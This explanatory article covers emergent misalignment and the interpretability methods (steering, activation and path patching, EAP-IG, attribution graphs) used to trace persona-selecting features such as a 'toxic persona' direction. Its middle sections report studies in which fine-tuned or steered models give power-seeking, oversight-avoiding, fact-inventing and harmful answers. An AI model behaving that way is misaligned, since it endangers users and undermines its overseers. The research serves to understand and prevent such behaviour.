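# What a persona-selecting feature activates downstream in a language model

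## What is a persona-selecting feature, and why ask what it activates?

A persona-selecting feature is a direction in a language model's internal state that changes which character the model speaks as, and so changes many of its behaviours at once. Adding a multiple of one such direction to the state of an ordinary chat assistant can make it answer like a film villain on subjects as different as religion and world history. Subtracting it from a model that already answers that way can restore much of the ordinary assistant's behaviour. Researchers established this by changing the state partway through the model and reading the model's output. How the later layers turn that change into particular words is much less well understood.

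### Layers, directions and dictionaries

Nearly all current chatbots are transformers, networks that predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for example from a noun to a pronoun that refers to it. The MLP processes each position separately, computing new information from what is already there.

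Neither kind of component replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so the vector at a position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out some detail, for layer $\ell$:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best become the most likely to come next.

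Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, what layer 10 writes is still there at layer 11 and at layer 40, unless some component cancels it. Many later components can therefore read the same signal. Components that help write a signal are upstream of it, and components that read it and carry its effect to the output are downstream. We can know which components write a signal and still know little about which ones use it, or for what.

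A direction is a particular mixture of the numbers in the vector. Suppose the vector had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction of interest ran along the second axis. The state then has 4 units along that direction. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs: with a strength of 2, the state becomes (3, 6). Ablation means taking out whatever lies along the direction, which leaves (3, 0). In general, for a direction $v$ of length one,

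$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Researchers can also ablate a component, such as a single attention head, by removing its contribution to the sum. A direction is a trait direction if steering along it or ablating it changes how strongly a trait shows in the model's behaviour.

There remains the problem of finding a direction worth testing, since a space of several thousand dimensions has no shortage of them and the individual numbers rarely mean anything readable. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

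$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction, and $a_i$ is how active entry $i$ is on the token. Nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder only for reconstructing accurately from few entries. After training, people (or other models) name an entry by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Each entry is a sparse feature, and its name is an interpretation that is sometimes unreliable.

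### Emergent misalignment

Researchers found the best-known persona-selecting features while trying to explain a strange result about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. According to a summary in Nature Asia (2026), the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Broad misbehaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

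Insecure code is only one way to produce emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced it with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. OpenAI's plain-language account of the same work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked for ten ways to make money quickly. Its first suggestion was freelance work before fine-tuning on bad car advice and robbing a bank afterward.

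Nothing in a wrong answer about brake pads mentions banks. So what did the training change?

### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues looked for the answer by comparing the model's sparse features before and after fine-tuning. They guessed that whatever drives the generalisation was already present before fine-tuning, so they trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using general pre-training text. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on any one token. They then ran 44 test questions through the original and fine-tuned models and calculated how much each feature's average activation changed. They ranked the features by the increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and numbered each feature by its rank.

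A rise in activation is only a correlation. A feature for sarcasm might rise because the answers have become sarcastic, without helping to make them so. To test for causation, the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features in turn, adding the feature's direction at every token with a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the activations at that layer. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They used these results to select a final ten features.

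The strongest of the ten features was number 10 in the ranking. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it is most active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its restrictions. It is especially active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a transgressive character, and its peak activation separates these from other jailbreaks quite well (an AUROC of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm.

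Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, a single direction at one layer, raised its misalignment score from 0 to 57%. This score is the percentage of answers that a grading model judged malicious, illegal or unethical. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of bad advice had about as much effect, producing scores between 56% and 71% in the same evaluation, while the model fine-tuned on insecure code scored 20%. Among the ten features, a feature for sarcastically bad advice had the second-largest effect, raising the score to 43%, and the weakest raised it to 6%.

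Subtracting the direction in the misaligned models also worked, reducing misalignment, though less evenly. According to OpenAI, misalignment almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Presumably something besides this feature keeps the legal model misaligned. One possible cause is that training on bad advice also weakens features tied to the helpful assistant, as OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports.

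Fine-tuning on wrong advice plausibly strengthens the feature because the feature helps the model predict that advice. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model with it, the model's predictions of the training answers improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. A training process that strengthens whatever lowers prediction error would therefore strengthen this feature, and the model's suggestions of bank robbery would be a side effect.

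The team also tested separate kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates for the toxic persona feature vary quite a lot between them, which the single misalignment score does not show. The figures below are percentages of answers that showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, unsteered | Steered with toxic persona | Steered with sarcasm/satire | Fine-tuned on obviously wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
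| Power-seeking | 0 | 68 | 78 | 67 |
| Illegal recommendations | 0 | 54 | 43 | 96 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 1 | 34 | 59 | 88 |
| Avoiding oversight | 1 | 31 | 40 | 17 |
| Inventing facts | 0 | 16 | 81 | 100 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 0 | 22 | 84 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 10 | 11 | 38 | 64 |

Each feature had its own strength limit, so the columns reflect different steering strengths and small differences between them mean little. The zeros and near-zeros are harder to dismiss. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o give power-seeking answers two times out of three, but it did not affect factual accuracy and barely changed how often the model refused harmful requests. No single feature reproduced the profile of any fine-tuned model.

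This unevenness may reflect separate mechanisms, only some of which the feature activates, but the behavioural results in the table cannot establish this. A single mechanism that made the model "speak as a villain would" might produce much the same results, since a villain can seek power and still know the capital of France.

The feature's activity is also not simply proportional to its effect on behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into otherwise correct training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% wrong answers, while the misalignment score was still zero. The later layers may respond only once the signal is strong enough, or the 44 questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect a mild effect.

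Choosing between such readings would require tracing the later layers, which the study did not do. It measured and altered the state at the middle of the network and then graded finished answers. The researchers also compared the feature's direction with the stored vectors of the vocabulary and found that it points towards tokens such as "killing", "attackers" and "executions". This comparison captures only the feature's direct effect on the output, in which the added vector travels down the residual stream unchanged and influences the final choice of word. Making words like "executions" more likely does not seem enough to produce a business plan for selling counterfeit goods. Attention heads and MLPs in later layers most likely produce much of the effect, and Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to study the circuits involved (the particular components and connections that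 carry out a behaviour).

### Directions from averages

A dictionary of two million entries is an expensive way to find a control. Chen and colleagues proposed a cheaper one in 2025 under the name persona vectors, and it has since become a common method. It starts from a trait that somebody has already named. As *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes the pipeline, it uses five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair induces the trait and the other suppresses it. The model answers 20 questions under every prompt, which makes 200 samples in all. The persona vector is the average state in the first group minus the average state in the second:

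$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

In this notation, from *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), $t$ is the trait, $D_t^+$ and $D_t^-$ are the answers with and without it, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, averaged over the tokens of answer $x$. The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two groups share, such as the topics of the questions, and leave the trait.

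The method is practical to repeat on a large scale, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* applies it to 53 traits. The method also extends to characters defined by how they think. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracts vectors for personas such as a strategic planner and an arbiter, and adds them to the residual stream at each step as the model writes. In one example, steering a reasoning model towards the arbiter partway through a problem made it commit to a solution and stop.

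A persona vector and a sparse feature are both directions in the residual stream, and steering treats them alike, but they can differ in what they represent. The persona vector is an average difference, so it contains everything that reliably separates the two groups of answers. If the malicious answers also happen to be shorter or ruder, the vector includes brevity and rudeness along with malice. A sparse feature may be narrower, depending on how well the dictionary separates the signals. This matters downstream because a vector that blends several signals could activate several mechanisms simply because it contains several signals.

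### The same test in open models

GPT-4o is closed, so outsiders cannot inspect its later layers, and it helps that the main result carries over to models with public weights. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same field, to exclude features that rise only because the training data is medical or legal.

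They read the descriptions of the features that shifted most, chose between 25 and 39 candidates per model, and steered with each. About one in five produced misalignment. The most effective, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, gave a misalignment rate of 62%, against at most 35% from fine-tuning itself. The best feature in Qwen reached only 16%, and the average over all the chosen candidates was below 5% in each of the three models with a reported average. Random features from the same pool of strongly shifted ones did almost nothing (0.2% or less on average), which rules out the possibility that steering hard enough with any feature makes a model malicious.

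The three strongest features in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of misalignment in answer to the same question: declarations of world domination, strict rules about how men and women should behave, and the rhetoric of mass mobilisation. The misaligned persona may therefore be a family of related personas. The features that were best at causing misalignment were also not always good at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the top feature failed to realign the misaligned models across all the fields tested, so a feature that can produce a trait is not necessarily the one a misaligned model relies on.

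### One control, many behaviours

A persona-selecting feature may work roughly as the word "persona" suggests, by selecting a coherent character that then determines the model's behavior, but some findings fit this explanation poorly. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some misaligned models act harmfully while describing themselves as aligned, which is odd if one character produces both the acts and the self-description. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* offers a different account, in which fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. In its tests, models trained on insecure code gave markedly different answers from ordinary models playing toxic characters.

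The steering experiments establish that power-seeking, illegal advice and cruelty to vulnerable users have a common cause, because changing one direction increases all three. But the behaviours could still work through separate mechanisms, just as a master switch can turn on a house's lights and heating together even though lamps and boilers work differently. If they do, some other signal might start one of the behaviours while the persona feature stays inactive, and anyone monitoring only that feature would miss it.

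There are two main hypotheses about how the active feature leads to the behaviours. The shared computation hypothesis is that the same downstream components, doing the same work, produce all of the trait's behaviours. The common trigger hypothesis is that the feature is one signal that switches on separate circuits, each specific to a behaviour.

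## How can patching follow a direction from its layer to the output?

To tell shared computation from a common trigger, we need to know which later components respond to a persona-selecting feature and what each passes on. The usual method is patching, which means running the model twice, copying part of one run's internal state into the other, and measuring how much the output changes. The result depends a good deal on which runs we compare and how we score the output.

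### The model as a graph

Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, the input to any component is the sum of what all the earlier ones wrote. If $z_i$ is the output of component $i$ and $x_j$ is the input of a later component $j$, then, apart from a rescaling step,

$$x_j = \sum_{i \text{ before } j} z_i$$

We can draw this as a graph. The components are its nodes, and each term in the sum is an edge that carries one component's output into another. Nearly every component has an edge to every later one, so edges outnumber components. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers.

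Because the terms form a sum, a researcher can replace one and leave the rest alone. A steering direction is one more node in the graph. Its output is $\alpha v$, and it has an edge to every component after the layer where the researcher adds it and to the final step that scores the tokens. Earlier components do not change, so the search can ignore them.

### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the basic technique with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved value. If this makes the model more likely to answer "Paris", that MLP carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

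The most common measure of this leaning is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts the scores into probabilities. Logits are close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so whatever a component adds to the stream also adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference.

Patching reveals only what differs between the two runs. Some components may encode that the sentence is in English, but they do so for both prompts, and replacing a value with itself has no effect.

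A researcher can patch a component's steered value into an unsteered run to test whether that value is enough to produce some of the effect of steering. She can also patch the unsteered value into a steered run to test whether the effect depends on the steered value. Researchers call the first method denoising and the second noising, and the two can give very different results.

### Path patching

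An ordinary patch changes what every later component receives. If patching a head in layer 16 changes the model's output, the head may have affected the token scores directly, or it may have affected them mostly through an MLP in layer 20. Path patching distinguishes these cases by changing only what one component passes to another.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the method to study how GPT-2 small chooses the right name to finish sentences such as "John gave a bottle of milk to". To test the path from head A to a later head B, the researchers run the original prompt with A's output taken from a different prompt and every other head frozen at its original output, and record what B computes. They then run the original prompt again, replacing only B's value with the recorded one. Any change in the model's answer must come from A's effect on B.

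To measure head A's direct effect on the output, the procedure uses the final state of the residual stream in place of B. It does not freeze the MLPs, so this "direct" effect includes any effect A has through them. If the MLPs were frozen as well, the test would be stricter and the measured direct effect of the same head could be smaller.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

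$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route to the output: straight there, through $f_0$, through $f_1$, and through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. If we give each copy its own label,

$$y = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

we can change one copy at a time. Changing only $x_3$ measures the route through both layers. Changing only $x_0$ measures the direct route.

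For a trait direction, we would set each copy to either the steered or the unsteered state. The direct route to the output then accounts for the part of the effect that the vocabulary comparison captured for the toxic persona feature, and the other routes account for the rest.

The number of routes doubles with each added layer, so nobody tests them all. Researchers can instead work backwards from the output. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* for questions about which objects are in which box. They first found the heads that raise the score of the correct object, then the heads that feed those, and so on through four groups.

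The other option is to start with a hypothesis about which routes matter and measure how much of the behaviour they explain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of how a small model continues a phrase it has already seen, in which one attention head passes information to another. The routes in that account explained only 28% of the effect. Adding routes that the researchers found by inspecting the heads raised the figure to 49%.

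### Three routes to one score

Suppose adding a direction raises an output score by 3.0. The score might be the logit of a malicious next word minus the logit of a harmless one. Of the 3.0 increase, 2.0 passes through an MLP, 0.5 through an attention head, and 0.5 goes directly to the output.

To check this, we steer the model but hold the MLP's output at its unsteered value. The rise shrinks from 3.0 to 1.0, so the MLP contributed 2.0. Holding the head's output fixed instead reduces the rise by 0.5, and so does cancelling only the direct edge. The three reductions sum to 3.0, and inserting each route alone into an unsteered run would produce increases of the same sizes.

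The sum is correct because no route passes through both the head and the MLP. If the MLP also took the head's output as input, a fourth route would run through the head and then the MLP. Holding the head at its unsteered value would block that route too, so the head would appear to carry more than 0.5, and we would need path patching to separate the contributions of the two routes through the head.

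Patching results are harder to interpret when a later component acts as a gate. Suppose instead that the MLP and the head both feed a later component, which adds 2.5 to the score only if it receives the steered output of both. The total effect is still 3.0. Removing either one alone now lowers the score by 2.5, and inserting either one alone adds nothing. If the later component needs only one of the two, removing either one alone changes nothing, and inserting either one alone adds 2.5.

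| Route tested alone | Separate routes | Both needed, removing | Both needed, inserting | Either enough, removing | Either enough, inserting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Attention head | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The sum matches the true effect only in the first column. With a gate, the MLP's share of the effect has no single value, because the 2.5 comes from the combination.

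Such arrangements occur in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are normally idle but take over when a researcher disables another head. They cite an estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of the loss, so an important head can look fairly unimportant when removed. For this reason, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend patching in both directions in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Removal reliably finds the inputs to a gate that needs all of them, and insertion finds the inputs to a gate that needs only one.

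### Scoring every edge at once

Exact patching needs at least one run of the model for each edge on each prompt. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces steering through graphs of 8,790 edges in Gemma 2 2B, 124,441 in Llama 3.2 3B and 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) uses a graph of 194,117 edges for the later layers of Qwen2.5 7B. Patching each of those 194,117 edges separately on 64 prompts would take more than 12 million runs.

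Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate based on gradients. The gradient of the output measure $m$ with respect to a component's input is the rate at which $m$ changes as that input changes. Since the input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry, a small change along any edge has the same effect as the same change to the whole input, so one gradient works for every edge into the component. EAP estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying this gradient by the difference between what the edge carries in the two runs. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients, however many edges there are.

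EAP's estimate fails where the output measure is flat. Suppose an edge's value rises from 0 in the corrupted run (without the behaviour under study) to 2 in the clean run (with it). The output measure rises by 3 as the value goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. Patching the edge would change the output measure by 3, but the gradient at the clean end is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

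Hanna and colleagues fixed this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs, a technique called integrated gradients. The result is EAP-IG. For an edge from $i$ to $j$, the score is

$$s_{i \to j} = \left(z_i^{\text{clean}} - z_i^{\text{corr}}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{\text{step } k}$$

where each step is a run of the model on a blend of the corrupted and clean inputs, moving gradually from the first to the second. In the example, four evenly spaced points at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 have gradients of 3, 3, 0 and 0. The average is 1.5, and multiplying by the difference of 2 gives the correct answer, 3. Hanna and colleagues found five steps to be enough in practice, which still means only a handful of passes.

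On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the real patching scores they approximate, but this did not always produce a good circuit. In the task of choosing the right name, circuits from EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%. Chen and colleagues also report that gradient estimates from the simpler EAP method, when used to estimate the effects of removals, miss every input to a gate that needs only one of its inputs.

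Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify another weakness of EAP-IG, which multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a component's output, as if that output changed at a steady rate between the two runs. When most of the change happens in one stretch, the gradients from the other stretches count for too much. They prove that EAP-IG can therefore rank two additive branches in the wrong order. Their alternative method weights each gradient by how much the output changed during that step, and it selected edges at least as consistently as EAP-IG across fresh samples of prompts.

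### Two runs of the same prompt

Circuit studies normally compare two different prompts. To follow a direction, Cheng and colleagues use the same prompt twice, with the steered run as the clean endpoint and the unsteered run as the corrupted one. The blends between them are then runs with weaker steering. At step $k$, the state at the steering layer is

$$h^{(k)} = h + \frac{k - \tfrac{1}{2}}{T}\,\alpha v$$

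With ten steps and a full strength of 1, the model runs at strengths of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. This suits a persona feature well because later layers may respond to it only above some threshold. A gradient taken at one strength could miss that response, but the average over all ten should include it, unless the response is so abrupt that it falls between two steps.

Traits also show in whole answers, and steered and unsteered answers soon diverge. Once one run has begun "Sure" and the other "I'm sorry", comparing their tenth words is pointless. Cheng and colleagues therefore let the steered model write its answer first, then feed that fixed answer through both runs (teacher forcing), so that both have the same preceding text at each position. The measure $m$ is the logit of the next token ranked highest in the steered run minus the logit of the one ranked highest in the unsteered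 run.

The researchers drop positions where the steered and unsteered runs prefer the same token, since there is no difference to explain. In Gemma 2 2B, this left about 40,000 of 154,000 positions, so steering changed the preferred next token only about a quarter of the time. An edge's final score is its average over the remaining positions and all the answers. The team also repeats the procedure with the unsteered answer as the fixed text and the two runs' roles reversed. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu score positions in much the same way, with five steps.

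Teacher forcing can hide indirect effects of steering. Both runs read the same steered answer, so any effect its earlier words have by themselves cancels out of the comparison. For example, a villainous opening sentence might be enough to make an unsteered model continue in the same way. The method would then find what produced the opening but little for the rest of the answer, even though the steering was indirectly responsible for all of it.

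### Faithfulness and the ablation score

Once every edge has a score, the researchers keep those with the largest scores, positive or negative, and usually discard any that do not lie on a complete route from the steering layer to the output. The remaining edges are the candidate circuit, and two further experiments test it. The first lets only the circuit's edges carry their steered values and fixes all other edges at their unsteered values. The second does the opposite. As Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu define them, the faithfulness $F$ and the ablation score $N$ are

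$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{corr})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corr})} \qquad\qquad N = \frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{circuit ablated})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corr})}$$

Suppose that steering moves the output measure from 0 to 4. With only the circuit active, the measure reaches 3.4. With the circuit removed and everything else steered, it reaches 0.2. Then

$$F = \frac{3.4 - 0}{4 - 0} = 85\% \qquad\qquad N = \frac{4 - 0.2}{4 - 0} = 95\%$$

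The circuit alone reproduces 85% of the effect, and removing the circuit eliminates 95% of it. Many studies follow Hanna and colleagues in calling a circuit faithful at 85%. This threshold is a convention, and it means little unless the circuit's size is also reported, because the whole graph always scores 100%.

$F$ and $N$ can differ widely, depending on the gate. A candidate circuit might contain the direct edge and the MLP route but leave out the attention head. If the later component needs both the MLP and the head, this circuit alone gives 0.5 out of 3.0 ($F$ = 17%), yet removing it leaves nothing ($N$ = 100%). If either is enough, the circuit gives the full 3.0 ($F$ = 100%), but removing it leaves 2.5 because the head still opens the gate ($N$ = 17%). A study that reports only $F$ could therefore miss an entire backup route, in which case cutting the circuit would fail to block the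 trait.

Either score can exceed 100%, because some components work against the effect and a circuit that leaves them out may overshoot. Averages can also hide a wide spread between prompts, though Wu and colleagues argue that the most extreme scores are mostly harmless. These scores tend to come from prompts where the full effect is small, so dividing by it turns a modest error into a huge percentage.

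### How the comparison shapes the circuit

A circuit explains the difference between two runs as measured by one score, so changing the runs or the score can change the circuit. If the corrupted run is an unsteered one, the method finds edges that carry the added vector. A researcher could instead compare an ordinary run with one in which she has ablated the direction, to look for edges that depend on the model's own activity along it. Or she could use a second prompt that asks for the opposite trait, but this changes much more of the model's state than one direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use several of these comparisons and state which one produced each circuit.

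Comparing steered and unsteered runs of one prompt misses edges that have the same value in both. For example, a component might recommend robbery when it receives both a villainous signal and the information that the user wants money. The user wants money in both runs, so any edge that carries only that information gets a score of zero. When the researcher tests the circuit, the edges outside it have their unsteered values, so the component still receives the information. The circuit can therefore have an excellent $F$ and still omit one of the two inputs the component needs. This matters for the common trigger hypothesis, since circuits specific to one behaviour may well combine the persona signal with information about the topic.

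*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of output measure, like the method of corrupting the prompt, could lead to different interpretations. Probabilities are especially hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They prefer the logit difference, but it can rise just because a patch has damaged the model and weakened the competing answer. It also covers only two tokens, while steering changes the scores of the whole vocabulary. To check whether this limitation affected their results, Cheng and colleagues repeated their circuit search with a measure that compares all the token probabilities, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as the originals.

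Settings that seem minor can change which circuit a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched a small Llama model for the circuit that completes a range of years with a later year. They changed how EAP-IG combined scores across prompts and what it used as the corrupted value. One version found 28 edges and the other 10, and the reported overlap works out to three shared edges. Yet each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuit also changed with the strength of the corruption, so a circuit found at one steering strength may not hold at another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that EAP is sensitive even to the names in the prompts.

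This instability makes it harder to compare the circuits behind two behaviours. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are", fell into two groups according to the sentence template. The groups had almost no edges in common, although the grammatical task was the same. Rewording was less disruptive in the work of Méloux and colleagues, whose circuits for paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.80, where 1 means identical. The effect of wording probably depends on the task and on how different the sentences are. Little overlap between a circuit for power-seeking and one for dangerous health advice would show that the behaviours have separate mechanisms only if two differently worded questions about power-seeking gave circuits with clearly more overlap.

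## How do attribution graphs show which features a persona feature activates?

Patching can show that the MLP in layer 20 carries two thirds of a persona feature's effect, but not what that MLP computes. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, and many respond to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs instead split the MLPs into sparse features, many of which people can label. A researcher might then find that a feature for villainous speech activates a feature for criminal schemes, which raises the score of the word "rob".

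Anthropic researchers published the current form of the attribution graph method in March 2025. They and others have since used it to trace a few persona-related features to particular behaviours, mostly one prompt at a time.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector that already exists. A transcoder imitates a computation: it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, using the same kind of sparse dictionary. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the output:

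$$a_i = f(e_i \cdot x) \qquad\qquad \text{MLP output} \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

The function $f$ returns zero for values below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Since each feature reads from and writes to the residual stream, we can calculate how strongly one feature drives another.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Models often strengthen the same signal layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders represent this as a long chain of near-duplicate features. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but its steps may no longer match the model's.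 In this example, the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph omitted.

### The replacement model and its edges

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts where the original's prediction was correct but its confidence was below 80%.

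To match the original model more closely, researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and, wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, add an error node that supplies the difference. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each head takes from each position) and the denominators in the normalisation steps that rescale the vector at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the local replacement gives the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

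Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is now linear, and the weight of an edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's input rises per unit of that activation. For per-layer transcoders and the direct route at one position, *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives $w_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot e_t$, which is the same for every prompt. Routes through attention heads add terms that depend on the prompt.

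Suppose a "criminal scheme" feature has a threshold of 2.5 and two incoming edges. A villain feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and a "user wants money" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4:

$$4 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.4 = 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2$$

The total input exceeds the threshold, so the feature is active at 3.2. Removing the villain feature would reduce the input to 1.2, and removing the money feature would reduce it to 2.0. Both values are below the threshold, so removing either source switches the feature off. The edge weights correctly divide the input between the two sources, but they do not predict how the feature's activation changes when one is removed.

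A comparison of steered and unsteered runs would not show the money edge, since the user wants money in both. An attribution graph measures each activation against zero, so the edge appears at its full value of 1.2. The graph also includes much that is unrelated to the persona, such as features for the language of the prompt.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the origin of anything they contribute is unknown. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features, and the rest began in error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, only 37% could be traced back. The problem can be much worse with unusual text. When the researchers traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not find where the refusal features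 got their input.

### Pruning, grouping and checking

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these rescaled weights, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

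The $A^2$ term covers two-step paths, $A^3$ covers three-step paths, and so on. Researchers then discard the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output token. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the smallest graph that retains 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same percentages. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, an 80% threshold left 55 nodes and a 95% threshold left 236.

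The researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes", such as three features that each respond to the word "digital". They tried several automatic methods and found none good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique that reduces the manual work. If two behaviours seem to pass through the same supernode, it matters whether they use the same features or different ones that a person gave the same label.

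An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it in the original model. They suppress or amplify a group of features, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and measure the change in later features and in the output. Across many pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. One layer after a disturbance, the responses of the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. A persona feature in the middle of a large model may act through dozens of layers, so the part of its graph furthest from the feature is probably the least reliable.

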